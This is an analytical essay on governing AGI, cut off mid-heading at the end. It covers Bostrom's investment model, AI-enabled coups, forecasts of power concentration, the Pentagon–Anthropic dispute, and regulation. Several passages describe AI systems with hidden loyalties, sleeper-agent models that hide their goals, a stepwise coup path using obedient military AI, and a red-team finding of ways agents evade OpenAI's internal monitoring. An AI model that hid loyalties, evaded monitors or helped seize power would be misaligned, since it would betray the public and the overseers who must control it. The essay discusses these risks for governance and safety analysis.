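In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave developing AGI to one or more companies that people and governments around the world could invest in. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. This arrangement would rely on property law, which is old and well tested, whereas a new world agency would take years to set up. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own shares and so have a reason to defend the arrangement.

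Shares could make racing less dangerous too. A country that owned part of the winning company would lose less by coming second, which corresponds to a lower e in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. When μ is 1 and two teams know their own and each other's capability, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. The real effect is likely to be smaller, and Bostrom accepts that a chance to invest would not by itself make China give up its own projects.

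Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. Even if every American had an equal stake, he puts the Gini coefficient of an American project at 0.96, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The figure for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. That is still extremely unequal, and control could be much narrower than ownership. In one of Bostrom's examples, founders' shares carry a thousand votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If founders' shares were 1 per cent of the total, they would have 91 per cent of the votes.

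Shareholders also depend on someone to enforce their rights. Forethought warns that a chief executive with obedient AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Bostrom suggests letting foreign governments hold digital keys to the data centres, so that the machines stop unless enough of those governments keep sending approval, but he is more concerned with a host government breaking its promises than with a rogue executive. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. He thinks competition is good if AGI is an ordinary technology, but that if AGI could escape control, the leading company needs a large enough lead to pause, which it wouldn't have with close rivals.

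### What 2026 changed

No developer had a commanding lead in late 2026, which is reassuring if the fear is that one company will overpower the rest. In the race model, however, a small gap makes the leader cut safety. An intelligence explosion, which would create a large gap, may also have become more likely. In early September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

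In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. This support from the companies' own leaders created an opening for the regulation that Hadshar and Davidson had thought "pretty feasible".

The American government chose a voluntary pact instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, although audits could still make each company safer. This weakens one of the main reasons for keeping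 several projects, because competition without binding rules is the kind Hadshar and Davidson worried about.

American officials explain their reluctance by pointing to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. That argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this view, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

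The United States and China have moved both towards and away from cooperation on AI. In late September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The military agreement may make accidental war less likely, but it does not slow AI development.

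If chip limits keep China from getting enough computing power to respond, merging Western developers would lengthen the American lead. Hadshar and Davidson said this was one way they could be wrong. Anthropic argues that tighter controls, and action against Chinese developers who copy American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it says Chinese developers have so far followed closely behind. Lawfare adds that a leader who speeds up often helps rivals catch up, because knowledge leaks. A merger might reduce leaks, but companies could also protect their secrets better without merging.

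The accord's weakness does not clearly support merging the projects either. A government that will not limit how fast six companies develop AI might not limit its own project, especially if it had created that project to beat China.

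## When a government holds the power

A head of government commands an army, a police force and a civil service, but their members can refuse an order. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. The attorney general refused and left office, and so did his deputy. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the uproar helped end Nixon's presidency within ten months.

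Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar cite this episode in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) as an example of a check that AI could remove. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A coup would be easier if such AI were openly loyal to one leader, had hidden loyalties, or were available only to a few people.

### Loyalty and access

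Leaders have to earn the loyalty of soldiers and officials, and can lose it, but developers could train AI workers to obey one person whatever he orders. A leader might want this even if he isn't considering a coup, since obedient staff make ordinary work easier. It is also hard to specify what the AI should obey instead. A president has legitimate authority over the armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires. An AI system may also know less about recent events than a human officer, so somebody could trick it into an unlawful act with false reports.

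Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the leader needs only three people, the chance is 86 per cent. Using many copies of one AI model adds little protection, because the copies will tend to obey or refuse together. This could also work against the leader, because if developers have succeeded in training the model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy will refuse, which makes them more reliable than any human army.

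An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. The head of an AI company is best placed to create one, though a government official or a foreign power might also be able to. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one disloyal generation can pass its loyalty to the next, and disloyal systems can eventually reach the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 this kind of deception was still basic and easy to detect. Inspectors may find it harder to detect in later systems, especially if their own AI is weaker than the AI they inspect.

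Exclusive access matters most if progress speeds up. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. During such a delay, officials who had demanded access on national-security grounds would have far better advice and hacking tools than judges, legislators or journalists. They might also be able to hide how capable the systems were, because AI would have replaced the researchers who would otherwise know.

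### One path to a takeover

Several of the scenarios in *AI-enabled coups* combine into a single path:

1. Tension with a rival country persuades the army to replace many of its soldiers with autonomous robots, and to do so quickly.
2. The president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first.
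3. The president also automates much of the civil service. Some officials resign in protest, and AI systems do their work.
4. Early access to the best models gives the president advice on weak points in the constitution and on which military systems would follow an unlawful order.
5. During a crisis, the president gives that order, and enough of the robots obey.
6. People strike and protest, but AI keeps the ministries and power stations running.

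Each of the first three steps has an ordinary justification, and the president need not be planning a coup when he takes them. Davidson and his co-authors think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting much less power than he ends up with. He also doesn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The fifth step is the most uncertain. Armies will probably not buy robots trained to take part in coups, so a plotter would have to guess how the robots would respond to an order unlike any in their training. A wrong guess could put him in prison. This uncertainty deters plotters, but good advice from an AI system could remove it. The path also depends on robots that can fully replace soldiers, and no army has those yet. A leader without them could take a slower route, using AI for surveillance, censorship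 and propaganda until elections no longer threatened him.

### Safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to include rules against assisting coups in their models' guidelines and their government contracts. Independent groups should test whether the models follow these rules, and auditors should search the models and their training data for hidden loyalties. Each developer's security measures should work even against its own senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They should also build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid merging AI projects unless other risks make a merger necessary.

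Buying AI systems from several suppliers limits the damage from a hidden loyalty in one company's system, but it does little against a president who openly commands all of them. Splitting the forces between several generals has the same weakness if the president can dismiss them. The most useful protection against such a president is AI that puts the law above his orders, and some way to stop him from retraining it.

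Davidson and his co-authors accept that a leader could dismantle many of these safeguards on his way to power, but they think he could not remove others alone, including legislative oversight and contract terms that software enforces. Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept limits, because any of them might one day live under a tyrant. Voluntary restraint by leaders has precedents, since George Washington and most of his successors chose not to seek a third term.

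### A forecast of 23 per cent

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate, which Forethought published in its newsletter, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, the cases where they do contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall chance of this outcome.

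Nonplus attributes more than half of the risk to routes that involve a head of government. It attributes only about 8 per cent to routes in which company leaders act alone, mainly because a government would probably notice if one of its companies became a threat, and could then step in.

One of the two largest routes to a government holding this power is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls the state, so he doesn't need a coup. He has to gain the lead and then turn it into power over other countries, perhaps by inventing weapons as important as nuclear weapons were, by growing his economy much faster than everyone else's, or by stopping others from building powerful AI. China is the obvious candidate, but it has far less computing power than the United States. Stealing an American model would give China the software but not the chips to run it on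 the same scale.

The other is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. The head of government has lawful authority and an army, and can keep regulators and prosecutors away. The company has the best AI and knows how to train it to serve the two of them. Madison expected ambition to counteract ambition, but here the two sides have more to gain by working together. If this happened in the country with the most advanced AI, other countries would be in danger too, because *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a coup there may be the best first step for anyone who wants to rule the world.

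The probabilities are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Nonplus gives wide ranges for them. Breaking a guess into parts can expose mistakes, but small changes in the parts also compound. For example, a route with four steps has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding if each step has a 50 per cent chance, 13 per cent if each has a 60 per cent chance, and 24 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance. Few people can tell whether an unprecedented political event is 50 or 70 per cent likely.

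Political forecasts about AI also have a poor record. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked the well-known predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* claim by claim. The technical predictions held up, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. The 23 per cent figure depends heavily on politics, so it is good evidence that one informed person takes the danger seriously, but weak evidence that the chance is 23 per cent rather than 5 or 50. The claim that governments are a bigger danger than companies deserves more confidence because others can check the argument for it, which is that a company would have to overcome the state, while a head of government already runs it.

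### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused an American government demand over military use of its AI model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

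On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost two to one on 25 September, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk of the kind covered by a 2018 procurement law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

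On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation.

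The exclusion remains lawful for now. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it lets them stand.

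A defender of centralised oversight can reasonably say that the government deserved to win its dispute with Anthropic, because elected officials, not a private company, should decide how the country fights. "Any lawful use" also leaves room for limits. If Americans want to prohibit autonomous killing or mass surveillance, Congress can pass a law that binds every supplier, whereas Anthropic's terms bound only its own customers. But this defence relies on a second institution, the legislature, having enough power of its own to restrain the executive.

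Pluralists can point out that Anthropic refused publicly and could take the government to court. One judge agreed with it, and more may. These are real differences from a country where the company's leaders would have gone to prison. However, Anthropic could not veto what the department did, because the department could buy from another company. If six companies could supply a system, and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. Having several suppliers protects the state against a disloyal company, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective.

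The dispute also exposes a weakness in one of the safeguards against coups. Davidson and his co-authors thought that a leader acting alone could not remove contract terms enforced by software. But Hegseth could avoid Anthropic's terms by removing the company itself, and he could do so much faster than a court could review it. The designation came five days after the refusal, while the ruling took almost seven more months, by which time the 180-day deadline had passed.

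The pressure extends beyond the department. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely. Other AI companies will notice this. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. The case also supports nonplus's view that governments can stop companies, at least while the companies' AI is too weak to resist the state.

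### Who restrains the overseer?

Supporters of centralised oversight have to explain what would stop the authority they propose from following the path to a coup. One answer is that the alternatives are worse. Forethought holds, though only weakly, that a government should lead the first AGI project, because company boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it. Governments have much more experience of constitutions and elections, but all of it comes from governments that needed people to do their work. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that modern democracy is a historical exception that grew out of unusual conditions, which may not last.

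Another answer is to build the restraint into the AI. A central authority could run on systems that obey the constitution and refuse to obey an official who breaks it. This is a better plan than trusting the official, but somebody has to train the systems, decide what the constitution means in new cases and approve updates. A ruler who can dismiss that person can have the restraint removed, and a ruler who can't no longer has the final say. This is Hobbes's regress again, and it leaves centralists to choose between an unrestrained overseer and a partly plural arrangement.

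Hobbes would have accepted an unrestrained ruler for the sake of order. That position is consistent, and it can be right if the dangers from everybody else are large enough. But it was easier to accept when a ruler who treated his subjects badly enough would eventually run out of soldiers willing to protect him.

### What the other institutions can still do

Pluralists also face a difficulty, because courts, legislatures and armies are made up of people and exercise many of their powers through people. A court can rule against a president, but somebody has to carry out the ruling. If the police are AI systems that answer only to the president, the ruling may change nothing. If those systems are trained to treat court orders as binding, courts could become stronger than they have ever been, since no officer would delay enforcement.

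A legislature's main leverage is its control of the budget, which is strongest early on. It can refuse to fund an automated army, require human officers in certain posts, or specify which orders military AI must reject. Budget control matters less later because robots don't need wages. Soldiers may desert if they go unpaid for months, but robots need only electricity and repairs, which a government that has already seized power can supply.

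Of the checks on a government, the army is weakened most when machines replace soldiers. Armed forces could keep people in a few posts that the machines depend on, such as those that release ammunition. This would preserve some power to refuse orders, but it might make the forces slower than a rival's, so every crisis would bring pressure to remove the people.

In a federal country, regional governments have their own police, courts and officials. American states also run elections, including presidential ones, so a president cannot cancel a vote just by ordering his own staff to do it. He could ignore the result, and a state's police could not stop an automated army, but he would have to ignore it openly. If some military systems obey the president only while his orders look legal, they might then refuse to help him.

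Citizens may also gain some new powers. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps people organise, resist and expose corruption. They think autocrats now find it much harder to hide what they do. Exposure helped bring down Nixon because he knew Congress could remove him. A ruler who no longer depends on Congress or public support can survive a scandal, so publicity works best while other institutions can still act on it.

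All of these institutions are therefore better at setting conditions for automation than at reversing it. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar suggested ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems. Judges and legislators could then check the executive's claims roughly as fast as it makes them. This would work only if the president couldn't retrain their systems or cut off their access. Even with better analysis, courts would have no army, so access to AI would complement limits on military AI but couldn't replace them.

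### An autocracy abroad

A country's checks and balances do not restrain foreign rulers, so independent courts would do little to protect democracies if an autocracy gained a decisive lead in AI. Centralists can argue that democracies should therefore put their best developers under one command to gain that lead first.

Central command would reduce one of nonplus's two largest risks but increase the other, because it would bring a head of government and the leading AI company together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an autocracy overtaking the democracies is 8 per cent and the chance of a takeover by a democratic leader and a company is 6 per cent. If central command halves the risk from abroad but doubles the risk at home, the total rises from 14 to 16 per cent. If it raises the risk at home only to 9 per cent, the total falls to 13 per cent. The case for central command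 depends on how much it reduces the risk from abroad and on whether anybody can build real checks into it at home.

Pluralists would rather slow the autocracy down. Controls on chip exports do this without merging any companies, though enforcing them requires a strong central power. If an American president seizes power, other countries could shelter his opponents, refuse to trade with him and stop supplying the equipment that chip factories need. Cutting off that equipment would hold back new data centres but leave the existing ones running. Another democracy with its own frontier AI would be a stronger check, but the five best-resourced developers all belong to American companies.

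## When a company holds the power

The leading AI companies have no armies, and the US government could occupy any of their US data centres within a day. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a fast enough burst of AI progress could reverse this balance of power.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting and risk, argues that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find flaws before attackers do, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to depend on it too. As long as several companies sell systems of similar quality, a customer who distrusts one can check it with another. An intelligence explosion could end that, because a lead of the same number of months would be worth far more progress. In Davidson's scenario, AI makes three years' progress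 in four months, nine times the recent pace, so a three-month lead would equal 27 months of ordinary progress. The only AI good enough to guard against the leader's AI might then be the leader's own, and people would have to rely on Claude, in Cotra's example, "to protect ourselves from Claude".

The company could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government, so that the police and the army ran on systems loyal to the company or its chief executive. Cotra compares this to a government staffed by foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

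The argument depends on five conditions, the last of which Cotra leaves mostly implicit:

1. People can defend themselves against advanced AI only with AI of similar quality.
2. AI research speeds up so much that a lead of a few months becomes a gap no rival can close in time.
3. The leader's AI reliably obeys the company.
4. Either the government comes to rely on that one company, or the company can use its best AI in private for long enough to build weapons.
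5. The government does not step in first.

The second condition does not hold yet, because the top companies are still close in capability. The government also has more than one supplier. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security records agreements in May with eight companies to put their AI on the military's classified networks. These agreements give protection while the eight are comparable, but if one pulled far ahead, contracts with the other seven would help little. If the third condition fails, the company doesn't get the power, but its AI might. Cotra warns that misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces could even cooperate against both governments.

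### Getting past the home government

Forethought and nonplus both think a company acting alone is much less likely to take over than a government, because the company would first have to overcome its own state. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so a company can't hide one from the state, and police can disconnect the power and arrest the managers. Until robots can build weapons without human help, the company would also need human workers, any of whom could report it.

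This advantage helps only if officials act early enough. The Defense Department punished Anthropic within days, while the appeals court took almost seven months to rule. At nine times the recent pace, AI would make more than five years' progress in seven months. Only the executive could act fast enough against a company that was extending its lead. A country that relies on this defence therefore has to let its head of government act quickly and with few checks, even though the head of government is more likely than the company to seize power.

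Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive controlling releases and much of what developers train their AI to value. That seems right if the company and the government come into open conflict, which the company would probably lose. A company has better prospects if its government depends on it or profits from it, and so never wants a confrontation.

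### Keeping the best models inside

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

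Employees who want to keep a dangerous model inside the company are trying to protect the public, but they would also create the exclusive access that Cotra fears. One of her two proposed rules would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell would then have to stop using it, which would remove the company's private advantage without giving others access to a dangerous model. But the company would also lose a tool for safety research, and it would have a motive to persuade itself that the model was safe to sell.

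Access to the same model does not give everyone equal power. If a company runs a million copies on its own chips and its largest customer can afford to run ten thousand, the company gets a hundred times as much work out of the model.

Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to put obeying the law above obeying the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. This would help even with a model that never goes on sale. Both rules need a third party to verify compliance. Cotra also considered keeping several companies at the same level, but a tight race leaves less time for safety work, and she thinks that kind of parity would be hard to bring about.

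### Why size feeds on itself

Cotra's scenario depends on a sudden acceleration, but Vitalik Buterin's essay *Balance of Power* (2025) describes how power could concentrate without one. With economies of scale, an organisation twice the size of its rival can make more than twice the progress, so the gap keeps growing. Historically, two things limited the gap. Large organisations were inefficient because their members quarrelled and communication was difficult, and knowledge spread as workers changed jobs, countries traded and engineers took rivals' products apart.

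Buterin thinks two limits on company power are weakening. Large organisations tend to be clumsy, but automation removes much of that clumsiness by letting a few people run a worldwide operation. Companies also sell products that let people use a technology without controlling it. Someone who uses an AI model through a website cannot inspect or change the model, and cannot keep it if the company withdraws it.

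A small model shows how much depends on the spread of knowledge and control. Let d be the logarithm of the larger company's size divided by the smaller's. Suppose economies of scale widen d by a fraction a each year and diffusion narrows it by a fraction b:

next year's d = d × (1 + a − b)

Suppose a company is twice the size of its rival and a is 10 per cent. If b is 15 per cent, the larger company is 1.5 times the size of its rival after ten years and 1.3 times after twenty. If b is 5 per cent, it is 3.1 times the size after ten years and 6.3 times after twenty. These rates are invented, but they show that a modest fall in diffusion can turn a shrinking lead into a growing one even if no company behaves badly.

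Buterin proposes raising b by making companies share more. He points to the European Union's requirement that phones use a common charging socket, and to limits on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. Such rules need a state strong enough to impose them, but they don't give the state any AI of its own.

### National regulation

A national law could require a licence to train or use a powerful model, and let the government send in inspectors and order a shutdown. The United States has chosen not to do this. An executive order in June 2026 stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Some of those involved had wanted compulsory testing, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump who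 kept his influence after leaving the White House, secured a voluntary framework with a 30-day testing window.

The framework that followed in August lets the government review frontier models, but the administration does not plan to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller AI laboratories are unhappy about this. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) explains that the review covers only closed models, whose developers control access to them. This arrangement has drawbacks for supporters of centralised oversight, because the reviewing authority cannot compel anyone, and for pluralists, because the courts, the press and smaller competitors cannot examine its rules.

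Anthropic supports a bill that would go further. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) says the draft would have regulators block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. California's frontier AI law uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. The bill's threshold decides when regulators could block a release, and a company that harmed fewer people would still face ordinary criminal and civil law. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, is therefore unfair when he reads the threshold as permission for AI to kill up to 50 people at a time. A more serious weakness is that regulators could not use this power against a model that the company never meant to release.

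### Public ownership

Part-ownership might let a government influence what happens inside a company, which a rule about releases cannot do. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own 50 per cent of large AI companies. Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of the profits. Adam Thierer describes and rejects both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

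As with Bostrom's founders' shares, ownership does not guarantee control. If the founders' 10 per cent of the shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founders have about 53 per cent of the votes, while a government that owns half the shares has about 26 per cent. When the American government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake like that gives the public some of the profits but hardly any say in what the company builds. Owning shares also gives the government a reason not to regulate, because a government that owns half the company bears half of any profit lost to regulatory delay.

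Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He contrasts this with France's nationalisations in the 1980s, which paid the former owners huge sums. The public cannot see inside the laboratories, so it can only wonder whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Ackerman concludes that a few rich men should not decide whether to run such a risk, and he sees the issue as a struggle over sovereignty that the people must win.

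He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but it is probably too weak. The act lets a president put government orders first and direct scarce materials, but its powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A new law could authorise a seizure, but the government would still have to pay for it, because the American constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

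Thierer objects that public ownership would damage competition and freedom, including free speech. Like Hayek, he sees markets as a process of discovery in which many firms try different ideas. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. The objection about discovery is strong while several companies compete, but much weaker in Cotra's scenario, where one company has already won and the discovery is over. Thierer accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation as alternatives, so his argument against government ownership does not rule out a strong regulator.

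Sacks objects to the fusion of company and state. This problem is harder to solve, because an owner can influence what the AI says and whom it serves, and the company gains a partner that controls the prosecutors. Public ownership would replace a company that might defy the president with one that had every reason to please him, and nonplus considers such an alliance one of the two most likely routes to a takeover. Ackerman worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet confiscation would hand its AI to that same state. His plan would be safer if an independent public trust held the shares and the president could not dismiss its members or appoint them alone. But Sacks's opposition to compulsory rules leaves little to rely on except the companies' own promises.

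### What plural remedies can compel

Pluralists prefer several weaker instruments controlled by different parties. These differ greatly in what they can force a company to do, and most have little effect on a model that the company does not release.

| Remedy | What it can compel | Effect on a model used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust courts | An end to exclusive deals, data sharing, a break-up | Possible, but usually after years |
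| Interoperability rules | Products that work with competitors' products | None |
| Open-weight models | Nothing | None |
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Some disclosure |
| European Union | Information, fines, withdrawal from its market | Little |
| Evaluators inside companies | Nothing | Direct inspection, if the company allows it |

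Antitrust law can do the most to limit a company's power, but it is slow. The American government sued AT&T in 1974, and the telephone monopoly broke up ten years later. It sued Google over internet search in 2020, won a ruling in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in 2025 obtained an order to share some search data. An intelligence explosion could be over before a court held its first hearing in such a case. American law also permits a monopoly won by having a better product, and a company whose AI improved itself faster than anybody else's would have that defence.

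If a court split an AI company into three and gave each part a copy of the best model, all three would have the same blind spots. They could still refuse one another's demands and compete on price, so the break-up would disperse power without making their errors independent. Antitrust can also obstruct safety, because competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. At the White House in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one". That is reassuring if they are moving towards caution, but members of a cartel also act together.

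Interoperability rules would let customers take their records, instructions and AI agents to a competitor. This would make it easier to leave a company that raises prices or behaves badly, and would give users some of the control over products that Buterin says they now lack. However, a company that has stopped caring about customers can ignore the threat that they will leave.

### Are open-weight models a real counterweight?

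Open-weight models are a check on a company's power that doesn't depend on a court or a regulator, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. The strength of that check depends partly on how far they lag behind closed models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, where defenders most need to keep up.

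These lags are short enough to limit a company's ordinary commercial power. If a developer tripled its prices or refused to serve newspapers that criticised it, it would lose customers to a free model about as good as its own was in late summer.

Open-weight models are a much weaker check on the kind of power that Cotra describes. Raschka measured how far they lag behind models on sale, but the companies hold stronger models internally. If those are another two months ahead, the true lag is five months. At nine times the recent pace of progress, five months would equal almost four years at the recent pace. Secrecy could also lengthen the lag, because developers of open models can learn from a competitor's model by querying it, but not if the competitor never sells it.

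Users of open models also need chips to run them. A university can download the same model as a company with a million chips, but it can't run nearly as many copies. The supply of new open models depends on a few developers, mostly Chinese, who can stop publishing whenever they like. If they did, the old models would remain available but would soon be out of date. Open weights also spread dangerous abilities to people whom nobody can supervise. For these reasons, they are best seen as a useful restraint on prices and censorship, but poor protection against a company that pulls far ahead.

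### Several regulators

Some American states have regulated large AI developers, though Congress has not. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

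California also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the closest these laws come to addressing Cotra's concern. The summaries give someone outside the company a chance to notice a problem, but the company writes both the assessments and the summaries.

None of the three states requires a licence, and the penalties are small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about 17 hours' revenue for the smallest company its law covers and ten minutes' revenue for one a hundred times larger. The European Union's AI Act is much stricter on general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the EU can order a model off its market. But a company could leave that market and continue elsewhere, and the act contains little about models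 that a developer uses only for its own research.

Having several regulators still helps, because a company that persuades one not to act has to persuade the others too, and a president cannot repeal a state's law. But Congress can override state laws, and a single federal act could remove all three laws at once. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules.

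### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine internal models directly, which most regulators cannot do. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says the company cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements under which METR and three other organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

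Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, used this kind of access to spend three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

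OpenAI made that change voluntarily. An evaluator can embarrass a company, and perhaps alarm a regulator or an investor, but cannot order it to stop. The company also decides whether to renew the evaluator's access, which is the kind of dependence Madison warned against.

### The White House commitments as a test

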